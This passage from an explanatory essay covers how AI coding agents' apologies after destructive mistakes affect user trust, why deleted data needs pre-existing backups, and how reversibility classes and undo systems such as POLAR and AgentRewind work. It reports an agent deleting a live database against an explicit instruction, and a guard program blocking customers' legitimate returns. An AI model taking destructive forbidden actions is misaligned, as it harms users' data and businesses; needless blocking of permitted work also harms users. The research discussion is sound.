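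Other methods in which a model criticises its own work sometimes did worse than no reflection. DeepSeek-V3 completed 62.36% of the ScienceWorld tasks with a method called Reflexion and 51.66% with one called Self-Refine. But with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, Self-Refine raised the success rate from 70.11% to 74.91%. The poor results would be expected if Goedecke's argument is right, but Yu and colleagues suggest another possible cause. If the failed steps stay in the context, outdated observations from them can contradict the advice in the reflection.

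Goedecke prefers to rewrite the message before the mistake, which is close to what this system does. Rewriting it removes the failed attempt from the conversation and lets the user add what they have learned from it. Neither Goedecke nor Yu and colleagues compared a plain account of a failure with a grovelling one, so the effect of grovelling itself remains unknown.

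## What an apology does to the user's trust

An agent's apology may change what a user does next, even if it is little help in predicting what the agent will do. After a deletion, the user can let the agent carry on, supervise it more closely, take away its access to live data or stop using it. Psychologists have long studied how apologies between people affect such choices. Since about 2010, researchers have run similar experiments with machines that drop packages, misplace puzzle pieces or give bad advice.

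### The parts of trust

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as an intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about someone else's intentions or behaviour. A user who gives an agent the key to a live database accepts this kind of vulnerability. The paper distinguishes this willingness from the beliefs behind it.

Researchers usually divide those beliefs into three, which Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, list as ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is being good enough at the job. Integrity is keeping to principles the user accepts, such as honesty. Benevolence is meaning well towards the user. In Esterwood and Robert's examples, from *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human–robot interaction), a robot that makes an unintentional mistake fails on ability, and one that breaks a promise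 not to act against a teammate fails on integrity. A robot that undermines its teammate to serve somebody else fails on benevolence. No robot study had tested this last kind of failure when they wrote their review in 2022.

Trust repair is the attempt to restore trust after a failure. Esterwood and Robert describe four verbal forms of it, which the table illustrates with invented messages from an agent that has deleted a storage volume.

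| Repair | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Expresses remorse and admits fault | "I'm sorry I deleted the volume." |
| Explanation | Gives a reason for the action | "I assumed the volume served only the test system." |
| Denial | Rejects blame and points to another cause | "The hosting service removed it." |
| Promise | States a good intention for the future | "I will ask before I delete anything." |

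### Apologies for incompetence and for dishonesty

An apology confirms that the speaker did wrong, which lowers trust, and signals an intention to do better, which raises it. Kim and colleagues argue that the kind of failure determines which effect is stronger. People take one success as proof of ability, because an incompetent person couldn't have achieved it, and they excuse one failure, because competent people sometimes fail too. They judge honesty the other way round. They assume that an honest person never steals, so they take one theft as proof of dishonesty. Months of honest work afterwards do little to change their minds, because a dishonest person also behaves well when watched. A promise to improve should therefore restore more trust after a mistake than after a betrayal.

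To test this, Kim and colleagues asked 200 students to play managers who were hiring a tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter said the applicant had been accused, at her last job, of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In some versions she had allegedly not known the tax rules, and in others she had allegedly done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

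The apology generally worked better than the denial when the job candidate was accused of ignorance, and worse when she was accused of dishonesty. This affected how honest the students thought she was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her. A second experiment with 444 students produced the same pattern, even when an official investigation had found her guilty or innocent before the students rated her.

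Neither response fully restored trust. The applicant's ratings after she responded were well above the pilot study's ratings from just after the accusation, but generally still below its ratings from before the accusation.

The experiment also gives a reason to be wary of using restored trust as a measure of honesty. When the investigation found that the applicant had understated the income on purpose, the students rated her about the same on most measures whether she had admitted it or falsely denied it. Kim and colleagues suggest that managers may need to reward honesty more deliberately. But the students had no history with the applicant and no money at stake, unlike a user whose agent has deleted months of work.

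### How a user may interpret a broken instruction

The tax return was the same in every version of the interview, and only the stated reason for the error changed. A deletion can also be interpreted in different ways. Suppose a user tells an agent not to touch the live database and the agent deletes it. The user will probably see a failure of ability if the agent mistook the live database for a test copy, but a failure of integrity if the agent seems to have understood the instruction and gone ahead anyway.

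The PocketOS agent's message can be read both ways. The agent wrote that it had guessed and had not checked, which sounds like incompetence. It also wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, which sounds like knowingly breaking the rules. If Kim and colleagues' results carry over to agents, the second admission should be more damaging, because it confirms a fault that people are slow to believe anyone has overcome.

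"Integrity" may not be the right word for a language model, since an agent may break an instruction without anything like a decision to be dishonest. But the user's interpretation affects their trust even if it is wrong. An agent that dramatises its own wrongdoing may therefore lose more trust than one that accurately reports a mistaken assumption.

The closest experiments involve robots that did not do what a person asked. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Bai and Chen, in which a robot departed from a person's directions in a navigation task and then explained itself. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed external factors and worst when it blamed its own integrity. This fits the results with the tax accountant.

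Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game alongside a robot. Halfway through, each player called the robot for help with a fire and it did not come for 30 seconds. Half the players read the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot had to help someone evacuate the building first. The robot behaved identically in both versions. The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 10.

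| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but it helped trust recover almost completely. The explanation was also true within the game, where the robot was helping someone escape, and most people would approve of that reason. An agent that has deleted a live database rarely has a reason its user would approve of, so its explanation may not work as well.

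A denial is unlikely to help an agent much either. Esterwood and Robert point out that a denial can work only when there is some doubt about what happened, and that participants in robot experiments usually see the robot fail. An agent's user can often find the deletion command in the log.

### Experiments with apologetic machines

Results with robots have been mixed. Among the 22 studies in Esterwood and Robert's review, three found that apologies repaired trust, two found that they did not, and one found that they damaged it. Only one study found that explanations repaired trust, while five found that they did not.

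Esterwood and Robert then ran their own experiment on repeated failures. *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023) describes how 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these responses fully restored how trustworthy participants found the robot. Robert compared the result to "three strikes and you're out", but full restoration is a demanding standard, and the accountant's responses didn't meet it either, after a single accusation. The experiment is stronger evidence that repeated apologies have limits than that they have no effect.

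Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested what happens when a robot acknowledges its failures. Their 54 participants took turns with a one-armed robot to fill in puzzle shapes. The robot deliberately failed in three of the six puzzles by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to pick one up. After each failure it responded in one of three ways:

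- It carried on without comment.
- It said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to fix anything that needed fixing.
- It named the fault and apologised, and if a piece was missing or misplaced, it corrected that too.

Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the robot's first failure. When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, participants trusted it more if it acknowledged the failure than if it said nothing. When the robot had frozen, acknowledging the failure made no significant difference, perhaps because participants could see that it had started moving again.

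Trust also did not differ significantly between the vague acknowledgement and the full diagnosis with a correction. With only 54 participants, the experiment may have missed a modest difference, and it can't separate the effect of acknowledging a failure from that of apologising, because the robot did both. But the result suggests that a machine can regain much of the recoverable trust by admitting that something went wrong, even if it leaves the user to fix the problem.

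Other research finds that physical repair can increase trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Lane et al. in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking permission restored trust better than robots that waited for approval or did nothing. In an online study by Lee et al., people trusted a robot more when it attempted a repair, even an imperfect one, than when it did nothing.

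This preference could be harmful after a deletion, because an agent that rushes to rebuild lost files may overwrite data that recovery software could still have found. The user might trust the agent more for trying, although stopping and asking would have been safer.

A promise to improve can raise trust at first but reduce it more if the agent fails again. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Karli et al. in which a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than a simple explanation did. In another, by Nesset et al., a robot that made a promise and then failed again lost more trust than one that had offered no response to its failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate. An agent that writes "I will never do this again" usually has little power to keep that promise, and after a second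 deletion its user could therefore trust it less than if it had said nothing.

### Preferred apologies and actual reliance

*Who's Sorry Now* used written exchanges with a chatbot, which are closer to a conversation with an agent. Its 162 participants read about Alice, a user whose chatbot gave her a wrong reservation time, invented a citation or suggested careers based on a gender stereotype. They then saw apologies in pairs and chose one from each pair. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one added a cause and an empathic one described the effect on Alice.

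Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, but they preferred an empathic apology when the chatbot had produced a stereotype, and had no clear favourite when it had invented a citation. In about half the comments favouring an explanatory apology, participants said they appreciated the explanation. But in about 12% of the cases where participants rejected one, they said it made excuses or shifted the blame. Some felt that a chatbot that blamed its training data for the stereotype was avoiding responsibility.

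These choices don't show whether an apology would make anyone rely on the chatbot again. Every version also ended with the error corrected and Alice satisfied, so participants never judged an apology for an error that remained unfixed.

OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary of a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, describes two experiments that tested more directly whether people kept taking a machine's advice. Participants estimated someone's weight or attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave several accurate estimates, then made an obvious error. It then said nothing, simply apologised, or apologised and blamed either itself or something external.

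The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice, which is normally calculated as follows:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 60 kg, the adviser suggests 80 kg, and the person settles on 75 kg. The weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. If the same person later moves from 60 kg to only 66 kg after the same advice, the weight is 0.30, a fall of 0.45.

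That was the average fall for an AI that erred and apologised, compared with 0.34 for a human expert. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. In the weight task, reliance recovered more when the AI blamed something external, such as missing information in the input, than when it admitted a limitation of its own. OwnYourAI sells AI consulting and reports these results second-hand, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

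### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the severity of the failures. Esterwood and Robert found one study that examined severity directly, and in it explanations worked less well after more serious failures. Most experiments use mild failures, such as a robot putting a triangle in the wrong slot or a chatbot misstating the time of a dinner booking. Tabatabaei and colleagues chose failures that could not harm the participants or the objects, and warned people beforehand to expect minor errors. An apology that works in these conditions may not work on someone who has lost a business's records.

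The number of failures in an experiment also affects the result. Researchers can find that promises repair trust if the experiment ends just after a promise, but they will find the opposite if it continues until the robot breaks that promise. Both results can be correct. Nesset et al. found that the first failure damaged trust the most, so an apology after the first failure has more lost trust to recover than one after the third.

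Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a machine should accept blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people rated AI agents that apologised sincerely and accepted the blame for their mistakes as more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. This seems to contradict the weight-estimation result, in which blaming an external cause worked better.

One difference is that the agents in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* blamed other people, while the weight-estimating AI could blame its input, which doesn't offend anyone. Another may be how human the machine seems. *Who's Sorry Now* cites research by Kim and Song in which human-like agents restored trust better by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents did better by blaming external causes. A coding agent is hard to place on this scale because it works through commands and logs, but its apology may sound like a remorseful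 colleague's.

A questionnaire about trust may also miss an effect on what people do. In an experiment with 261 people that TU Dortmund describes, conversational agents responded to a simulated failure with either human-like repair strategies or explanations of the system. Both restored stated trust to a similar degree, but significantly more people kept using the agent after an explanation. In the *AI & Society* experiments, people reduced their reliance on the AI more than on the human, but their stated confidence showed no such difference.

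Kim and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Wood and Mitchell in which nursing supervisors said they would be less likely to discipline a nurse who had apologised for a mistake. The evidence was mixed on whether they also thought she was less likely to fail again. A user might likewise forgive an agent without expecting it to do better, which would be a reasonable response to most of the apologies described so far.

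### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Harland and colleagues call too much trust "overtrust", which can lead people to rely on a system when it puts them at risk, and too little "undertrust", which can lead them to reject a useful one. Experiments on trust repair mostly test whether trust rises. For a user deciding whether to give an agent access to live data, it matters more whether trust ends up better matched to the agent's reliability.

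An apology can bring a user's trust closer to what an agent's reliability justifies, or raise it too far. Suppose an agent makes a destructive error in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, both before and after it apologizes. Before the first deletion, its user assumed a risk of 1 in 100,000. Afterwards, the user is alarmed and assumes 1 in 10. If an apology brings the estimate to 1 in 500, the user's trust becomes more accurate. If it restores the original estimate, the user again greatly underestimates the risk and may give the agent back the access that allowed the deletion.

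The machine experiments suggest that words can change trust independently of conduct. The firefighting robot behaved identically for both groups of players, yet one group came to trust it much more. The puzzle robot that left the repair to its partner earned about as much trust as the one that did the repair itself. Neither experiment tested whether the resulting trust was too high, so they show a risk of overtrust but not how often it occurs.

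An apology may also encourage the mistaken belief that the agent has learned from the incident. In *Who's Sorry Now*, about 10% of participants' comments on the wrong reservation time and 14% of those on the invented citation expressed a belief that AI can improve over time. One participant wrote that the example should be enough for the AI to learn not to repeat the mistake. People often learn from a single embarrassing error, but apologising doesn't change a model's weights. A user who thinks the agent has learned may stop checking its work too early.

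Users can have good reason to trust an agent more even when it hasn't become more reliable. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research by Kahr et al. on logistics professionals who came to trust an imperfect AI planning system as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small adjustments. Their trust partly reflected their own growing skill at catching its errors. An honest explanation could help users develop this skill faster, for instance by revealing that an agent can't distinguish live volumes from test volumes.

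### Apologies and unwarranted abandonment

The best argument for letting machines repair trust is that people may abandon useful ones too quickly. Esterwood warns that a robot that has adapted after a mistake may never get the chance to do better. Robert adds that workers may try to bypass the robot, which could harm their performance and even lead to them losing their jobs. In the weight-estimation experiments, people reduced their reliance on an AI more than on a human expert after a comparable error. If the two were equally accurate, this extra loss of trust made people's estimates worse, and an effective apology could have improved them.

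This argument also has some force for coding agents. A developer who bans an agent after one bad command may go back to doing hundreds of safe, tedious tasks by hand. If the platform has since removed the agent's access to live data, the developer is reacting to a danger that no longer exists.

But the same apology would also persuade users to return to an agent that was still dangerous. The applicant in Kim and colleagues' study gained trust by apologising for incompetence whether or not she had since studied the tax rules. For the developer, the relevant fact is the change in access, which the platform can announce without expressing remorse. Jason Lemkin, for example, could rely on Replit's new safeguards without believing that the agent had reformed.

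### Information that would let trust follow reliability

A user first needs to know how much reliability the job requires. If an unattended task saves $20 of labour and a destructive error costs $50,000, using the agent pays only if such errors occur less than once in 2,500 tasks:

$20 / $50,000 = 0.0004 = 1 / 2,500

These figures are invented, but they show why a feeling that the agent is "pretty reliable" isn't enough. An agent that makes one destructive error in 1,000 tasks would seem excellent from day to day and still lose money at this job.

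The user would then need a record of how often the agent makes destructive errors at similar tasks with similar permissions. A short record is nearly useless for rare events. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if an agent has completed n tasks without a destructive error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 2,500, the user would need about 7,500 error-free tasks. Few users could collect that many before the developer replaced the model, but a company with thousands of customers could. It would have to publish the number of tasks as well as the number of failures, because users can't calculate a rate from failures alone.

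After a failure, the most useful information is what has changed. If the agent has a new key that works only in the test environment, or if someone has confirmed the cause and fixed it, the user has reason to revise their estimate of the risk.

Harland and colleagues suggest that an apology can inform users about a system's limits and how well it understands the effects of its behaviour, which would help them adjust their trust. For example, if an agent writes, "This key can delete live volumes, and I did not check which volume it would delete," the user can verify both claims.

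Systems can also base an agent's access on its record rather than the user's mood. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a study of construction-style tasks, found that people became less willing to give a robot more work after as few as two errors. It recommends that repeated errors automatically switch the robot to a mode in which it verifies its work, asks for human confirmation or falls back on a safer option. For an agent that can delete data, even one error may be too many, so the limit would also have to count near misses, such as a deletion command that the system blocked.

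The amount of trust a job requires also depends on how bad an error would be. If the user in the example could restore the data for $200, using the agent would pay as long as it made fewer than one destructive error in ten tasks. An agent that was far too unreliable when each error cost $50,000 could then be worth using, without behaving any differently or apologizing.

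## Why the means of undoing an action must exist beforehand

A database can be restored for $200 only if its data still exists somewhere. Once a file is gone, its owner can hire an expert or question the agent, but can no longer copy the file. Recovery then depends on copies and traces that already exist, including some that nobody made for this purpose. This is true however sincere or capable the agent is, because neither quality can bring back information that the deletion destroyed.

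### How an action destroys information

Suppose someone wipes a number off a whiteboard and writes 5 in its place. The old number could have been 3, 8 or 4,012, and the board would look the same. If they had instead added 5 to the old number, anyone who knew this could subtract 5 and get it back.

In general, an action turns a state s into a new state s′. If only one earlier state could have led to s′, then s′ and a knowledge of the action are enough to work out s. But if two earlier states lead to the same s′, a method that uses only s′ gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one of them. Recovery then requires a record, m, that differs between the two, and a method, r, of combining it with what is left:

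r(s′, m) = s

If N earlier states could have led to state s′, a record that identifies the actual one needs at least N possible values, or log₂ N bits. Undoing a file deletion requires a large record because the system would look the same after the deletion for almost any contents the file might have had.

The record needed to restore a deleted file must come from the state before the deletion, either directly or through some other trace of that state. After the deletion, people and programs have only the resulting state and any surviving records. If two different files would have left the same evidence, no one can tell from that evidence which file was there.

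The same limit applies to an apology. A model computes it from its context and its weights, with some random choices between words. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, states that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about its source. If S is the lost file, C the context, W the weights and A the apology, then

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; C, W)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The random choices vary the wording but have no connection with the file. The weights help only if the training data included the file or something close to it. A model might reproduce a common software licence this way, but not a rental firm's bookings. To do better, the agent has to use a tool to fetch a surviving copy or trace.

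### A price list with 200 rows

Suppose a file lists 200 products and their prices. An agent reads the first 40 rows, then overwrites the whole file by mistake. The tool call that read those 40 rows left them in the agent's context, so it can write them back exactly, but its context has no copy of the other 160. If the surrounding program has since replaced that part of the context with a summary, even the 40 rows may be lost.

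The context contains nothing about the other 160 prices. If each could be any of 1,000 equally likely amounts, there are 1,000¹⁶⁰, or 10⁴⁸⁰, possible versions of the missing rows, and identifying the right one requires a record of about 1,595 bits. Real prices are more predictable than this, so a good model would guess some of them correctly, but the user couldn't tell which without the original. A file full of plausible prices may do more harm than an empty one, because a user who finds an empty file will at least look for a backup.

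For some actions, the agent's context holds everything needed to undo them. If an agent renames a file, the command includes both the old and new names, so anyone can reverse it (unless another file already had the new name and the agent overwrote it). For such actions, an accurate list of commands helps with recovery, with or without an apology.

In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, a 2021 paper on automated planning, Faber, Morak and Chrpa call an action uniformly reversible if one sequence of further actions undoes it whatever the earlier state was. Setting a switch to "off" does not qualify. Someone can always undo it by turning the switch back on or leaving it off, but they need to know its earlier position to choose correctly. A one-bit record of that position is enough.

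### Recoveries without a planned backup

File-recovery software can restore a file when its owner has no copy, but it relies on data that was on the disk before the deletion. Deleting a file usually removes only its directory entry and marks the space as free. The contents stay on the disk until new data overwrites them.

One Railway customer got part of a database back in this way. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, mycal2 asked Railway to restore backups from April 2026 after finding a live database empty. The restores failed, but Railway's staff wrote that the backups were "fully intact". They later discovered that the rows had disappeared before the oldest backup, so every backup was a copy of an empty database.

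Railway instead rebuilt the main records from deleted data that was still on the disk. It could not rebuild some larger fields, such as photo galleries and opening hours. Nobody in the exchange blamed an agent for the loss, but the staff's assurance, like an agent's, could not add rows to a backup that had never contained them.

The PocketOS recovery may also have relied on a copy that the customer had not planned to use. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps off-site disaster backups in case of hardware failure, natural disaster or the loss of a data centre. These backups can still help after an agent's mistake, but customers can't count on them.

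A later Railway customer could not get the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reported that a command had removed every table in a business's database, and asked for the same help. The reply was that PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's API, whereas this command had run inside the customer's own database, where Railway could not roll back individual commands. The customer had also set up no backups.

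The reply did not explain why an off-site copy of the volume from before the command would not contain the tables. Perhaps no such copy existed, or perhaps Railway had no way to recover the tables from it. Either way, the customer could not get one and was left trying to decode Postgres's write-ahead log. The log records each change so that the database can recover from a crash, so it too was made for another purpose.

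PocketOS's customers used payment histories, calendars and emails to rebuild their bookings, and these were traces of the same kind. Each held part of a booking because another system had copied it when the booking was made. The customers could not use these records to recover a note that existed only in the deleted database, such as a request for a child seat.

### Classes of reversibility

Since recovery depends on what exists beforehand, people can judge how reversible an action is before an agent takes it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

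- R0, no effect: the action changes nothing, like reading a file.
- R1, restorable: the earlier state can come back exactly.
- R2, compensable: a known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost.
- R3, hard to recover: recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort.
- R4, irreversible: nothing can recall the effect or make up for it.

An action belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A log of every change may meet only the first of these conditions.

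*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions as idempotent (changes nothing), reversible, compensable or irreversible. The table applies both schemes to seven mistakes. The paper itself classifies the email, the settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup. Most of the other entries follow from the definitions.

| Mistake | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues |
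|---|---|---|
| Bad edit to a private file with a saved version | R1 | Reversible |
| Deleted database, backup only at the provider | R3 | Reversible, if the provider restores it exactly |
| Deleted database, no copy anywhere | R4 | Irreversible |
| Payment that the recipient will refund for a fee | R2 | Compensable |
| Settled payment that nobody will return | R4 | Irreversible |
| Email with wrong information sent to a client | R4 | Compensable |
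| Secret disclosed to outsiders | R4 | Irreversible |

The two schemes disagree about the email. Zhai and colleagues count a correction as compensation, while Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. Which answer is better depends on what the email said. A prompt correction may prevent all the harm if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but if it contained everyone's salaries, the recipients will still know them after reading the correction.

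How much of a leak can be repaired also depends on the secret. A company can replace a leaked password so that the old one no longer works, but it can't replace a leaked medical history. If an intruder used the password before it was changed, they still know whatever they read.

The class also depends on details that a tool's name does not reveal. Closing a browser tab, for example, can be harmless or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored the text from a plain text box, but Safari did not, and all three lost the text from an unsaved rich-text editor.

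This makes it hard to count irreversible tools. Waghmare and Sufi listed 536 tools that agents can use, of which 203 can change something. They rated 115 of these R4. But when Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, only 75 of his ratings matched the list's, and 67 were higher. The count is rough, but it gives no reason to assume most changes are easy to undo.

### Restoration and compensation

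Restoration brings back the state that existed before the action, while a compensating action leads to a different state that the people affected are willing to accept. After a refund, the customer has the money again, but the bank statement has two entries instead of none, and the bank may have charged a fee.

The difference that remains after undoing an action can be trivial. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent's tool added a table to a database. When they removed the table to undo this, the database kept an empty internal table that it had created for numbering rows, which most users would never notice. Cancelling a holiday booking can leave a larger difference if the hotel has since sold the room to someone else.

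Words can repair some of the damage when they serve as a compensating action. If an agent sends a client a misleading email, for example, it can send a correction. The correction helps if it gives the client the right information in time to use it. An apology to the agent's user would leave the client misinformed.

Zhai and colleagues point out that once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, nobody can avoid the cost of compensating for it. A better model might not have taken the action, but it can't remove that cost afterwards.

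The cost of undoing an action can change quickly. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has placed an order and needs to return to the point where the item was in its cart. Before the item ships, the agent can cancel the order, search again and add the item, at a cost of 1 each, or 3 in total. After shipping, it has to return the item instead of cancelling the order, which costs 10 and brings the total to 12.

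The number could exceed even 12, because the item may sell out while the agent is adding it, and the agent would then have to search again, perhaps many times. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish the least effort a recovery could take, which is the case "You can always return it" describes, from a guaranteed limit on the effort required. They suggest that an agent ask a person before acting if it has no acceptable guarantee.

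### Measuring how reversible an agent's work is

Zhai and colleagues summarise a whole task with a reversibility ratio:

ρ = (tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible) / (all tools available for the task)

If an agent has six tools for reading, two for editing drafts with saved versions, one for sending email and one for making payments, ρ is 8/10, or 0.8.

One study tested agents on simulated jobs, such as planning an event, in which the user changed the instructions partway through. Agents using the study's method of undoing only the necessary steps produced results with an average quality of 3.70 out of 5 at a ratio of 1, but only 2.92 at a ratio of 0.25. An agent that knew the new instructions from the start also did worse at the lower ratio, falling from 3.89 to 3.36, so irreversibility probably explains only part of the drop.

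The ratio is a limited measure of danger because it counts tools but doesn't account for how often the agent uses them or how much damage they can do. An agent with 99 tools for reading and one for deleting live databases has a ratio of 0.99. Zhai and colleagues also list creating and deleting a file as a reversible pair, but creating a file undoes a deletion only if someone has kept the contents.

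Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score individual actions instead. POLAR is a program that checks an agent's call before it runs. For each tool, a person writes down in advance what would undo it and gives that entry a weight, w, between 0 and 1, for their confidence in it. POLAR then looks for a way back and scores each step:

| Kind of step | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | w |
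| It is reversible while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

Suppose an airline's agent tries to change a flight, and changing it back would cost a fare difference that the curator has entered as a loss of 0.10. With a weight of 0.95, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, which is above POLAR's threshold of 0.80. If the loss were 0.20, the score would be 0.76, and POLAR would block the call.

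POLAR gives a sequence of steps the score of its worst step, so one outgoing email reduces the whole sequence's score to zero. This is sensible for irreversible steps but can hide costs that add up. Ten steps that each score 0.855 still score 0.855 together, although the user would pay ten fare differences to undo them. POLAR adds up losses only when choosing between ways of undoing the steps that have already passed its check.

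Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. At the airline, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. At the shop, the two strongest models lost more than 0.2. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods there, even though customers may well have asked for those returns and exchanges.

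POLAR's gains may not come from finding ways to undo actions. A version that refused nearly every change at the airline did about as well as the full one. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they can't show whether POLAR makes agents safer. But the experiment does show a problem with refusing every irreversible action, since people often want an agent to take one, such as sending an email.

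### Recovery point and recovery time

Even an exact copy may be old or slow to restore. The recovery point is the moment to which a restoration returns the data, so work done after that moment is lost. The recovery time is how long the restoration takes. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises users to measure both in a drill, by restoring a backup into a spare database and recording the backup's age and how long the restoration took.

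With one backup every 24 hours, a deletion just before the next backup destroys almost 24 hours of work. If errors are equally likely at any time of day, the average loss is 12 hours. People who work from nine to five and back up at three in the morning lose at most eight hours of work, but an agent that also works through the night could lose the full 24.

These figures apply only if someone notices the error before the next backup. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If a table disappears and nobody notices for a week, every daily backup may lack it, and the user has to go back to a weekly one. An agent that promptly reports a deletion can therefore save days of work, if a good backup exists.

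More frequent records allow a database to be restored to a point closer to the destructive action. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery (PITR), which continuously saves the log of changes and can return a database to the moment just before a bad command. But according to its guide, "Enabling PITR today does not let you restore to yesterday", because the log can be replayed only from the first full backup taken after the user turns the feature on.

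### The cost of an outage

Restoring every row of a database can still leave a large loss, because it does not recover the hours when the database was missing. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, alexeyondata describes learning at about half past midnight one day in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud service still had a snapshot of a course platform's missing database. The snapshot had existed all along, but the platform did not come back online until about ten that evening, more than 21 hours later, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone.

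Google Cloud accidentally deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with 615,000 members. The deletion also removed the fund's copy in a second region. UniSuper avoided losing data, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* reports that members could not log in or manage their money for about two weeks.

An invented example shows how the two measures affect the bill. Suppose a firm loses $400 for each hour its booking system is down and pays $50 to re-enter each hour of lost work. With daily backups and a 20-hour restoration, the average cost is

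12 × $50 + 20 × $400 = $8,600

Hourly backups would reduce the average loss of work to half an hour, but the total cost would still be $8,025. Halving the restoration time would save $4,000.

A delay can also make restoring a file destructive, because people keep working on it. Waghmare and Sufi had a writer change one paragraph after an agent had wrongly edited a different one. Restoring the whole earlier file removed both the agent's mistake and the writer's new work. Merging the versions kept the new work, but only because the researchers had saved the file before the agent edited it. When both changes were on the same line, the merge stopped and a person had to resolve the conflict.

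## How undo is built into agent systems

The writer's new paragraph survived that test because the researchers had saved the file before the agent edited it. An agent can run hundreds of commands in a session, so a program has to do the saving and keep the copies where the agent cannot delete them. A pre-committed undo is a way to reverse an agent's actions that someone sets up before the agent acts and that the agent cannot remove.

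Rollback of any kind is rare in research on agents. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions or other records between sessions. They found that this research focuses more on storing and retrieving such records than on governing or recovering them, and called rollback "the rarest capability". The survey is not exhaustive, and it covers research more than commercial products.

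Existing systems use four main designs.

| Design | What the system saves | When it saves | Who or what triggers the reversal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The agent's files and context | After every step | The agent | Anything outside the agent's folder |
| Transactions | Proposed changes and unsent messages | Before anything real changes | A rule, or a person who refuses approval | Tools the system cannot observe |
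| Recorded undo steps | The earlier state, or an action that compensates for the step | As each step runs | A failed step or health check | Undo steps that don't work |
| Delayed deletion and separate backups | The deleted data, or regular copies of it | At deletion, or on a schedule | An administrator | Losses that nobody notices in time |

### Checkpoints of files and context

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that saves checkpoints while an agent works. Each checkpoint has two parts:

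d = (c, s)

Here c is the agent's context and s is the state of its workspace, the folder it works in. AgentRewind saves the workspace to a Git repository outside that folder after every model output and tool call.

The agent decides when to return to an earlier checkpoint. It can call one tool to list the checkpoints and another to choose one and leave itself a note about what went wrong. A separate program then ends the session, restores the files and the context, and starts a new session from that point. The program reads the results of earlier commands from a log instead of running them again, so an agent that sent an email before the checkpoint doesn't send it twice.

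Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submitted unfinished work, an automatic checker rejected it and reported the first unmet requirement. The table shows the share of assignments that agents completed under each of four ways of responding to a rejection.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
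| Continue, with a monitor that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
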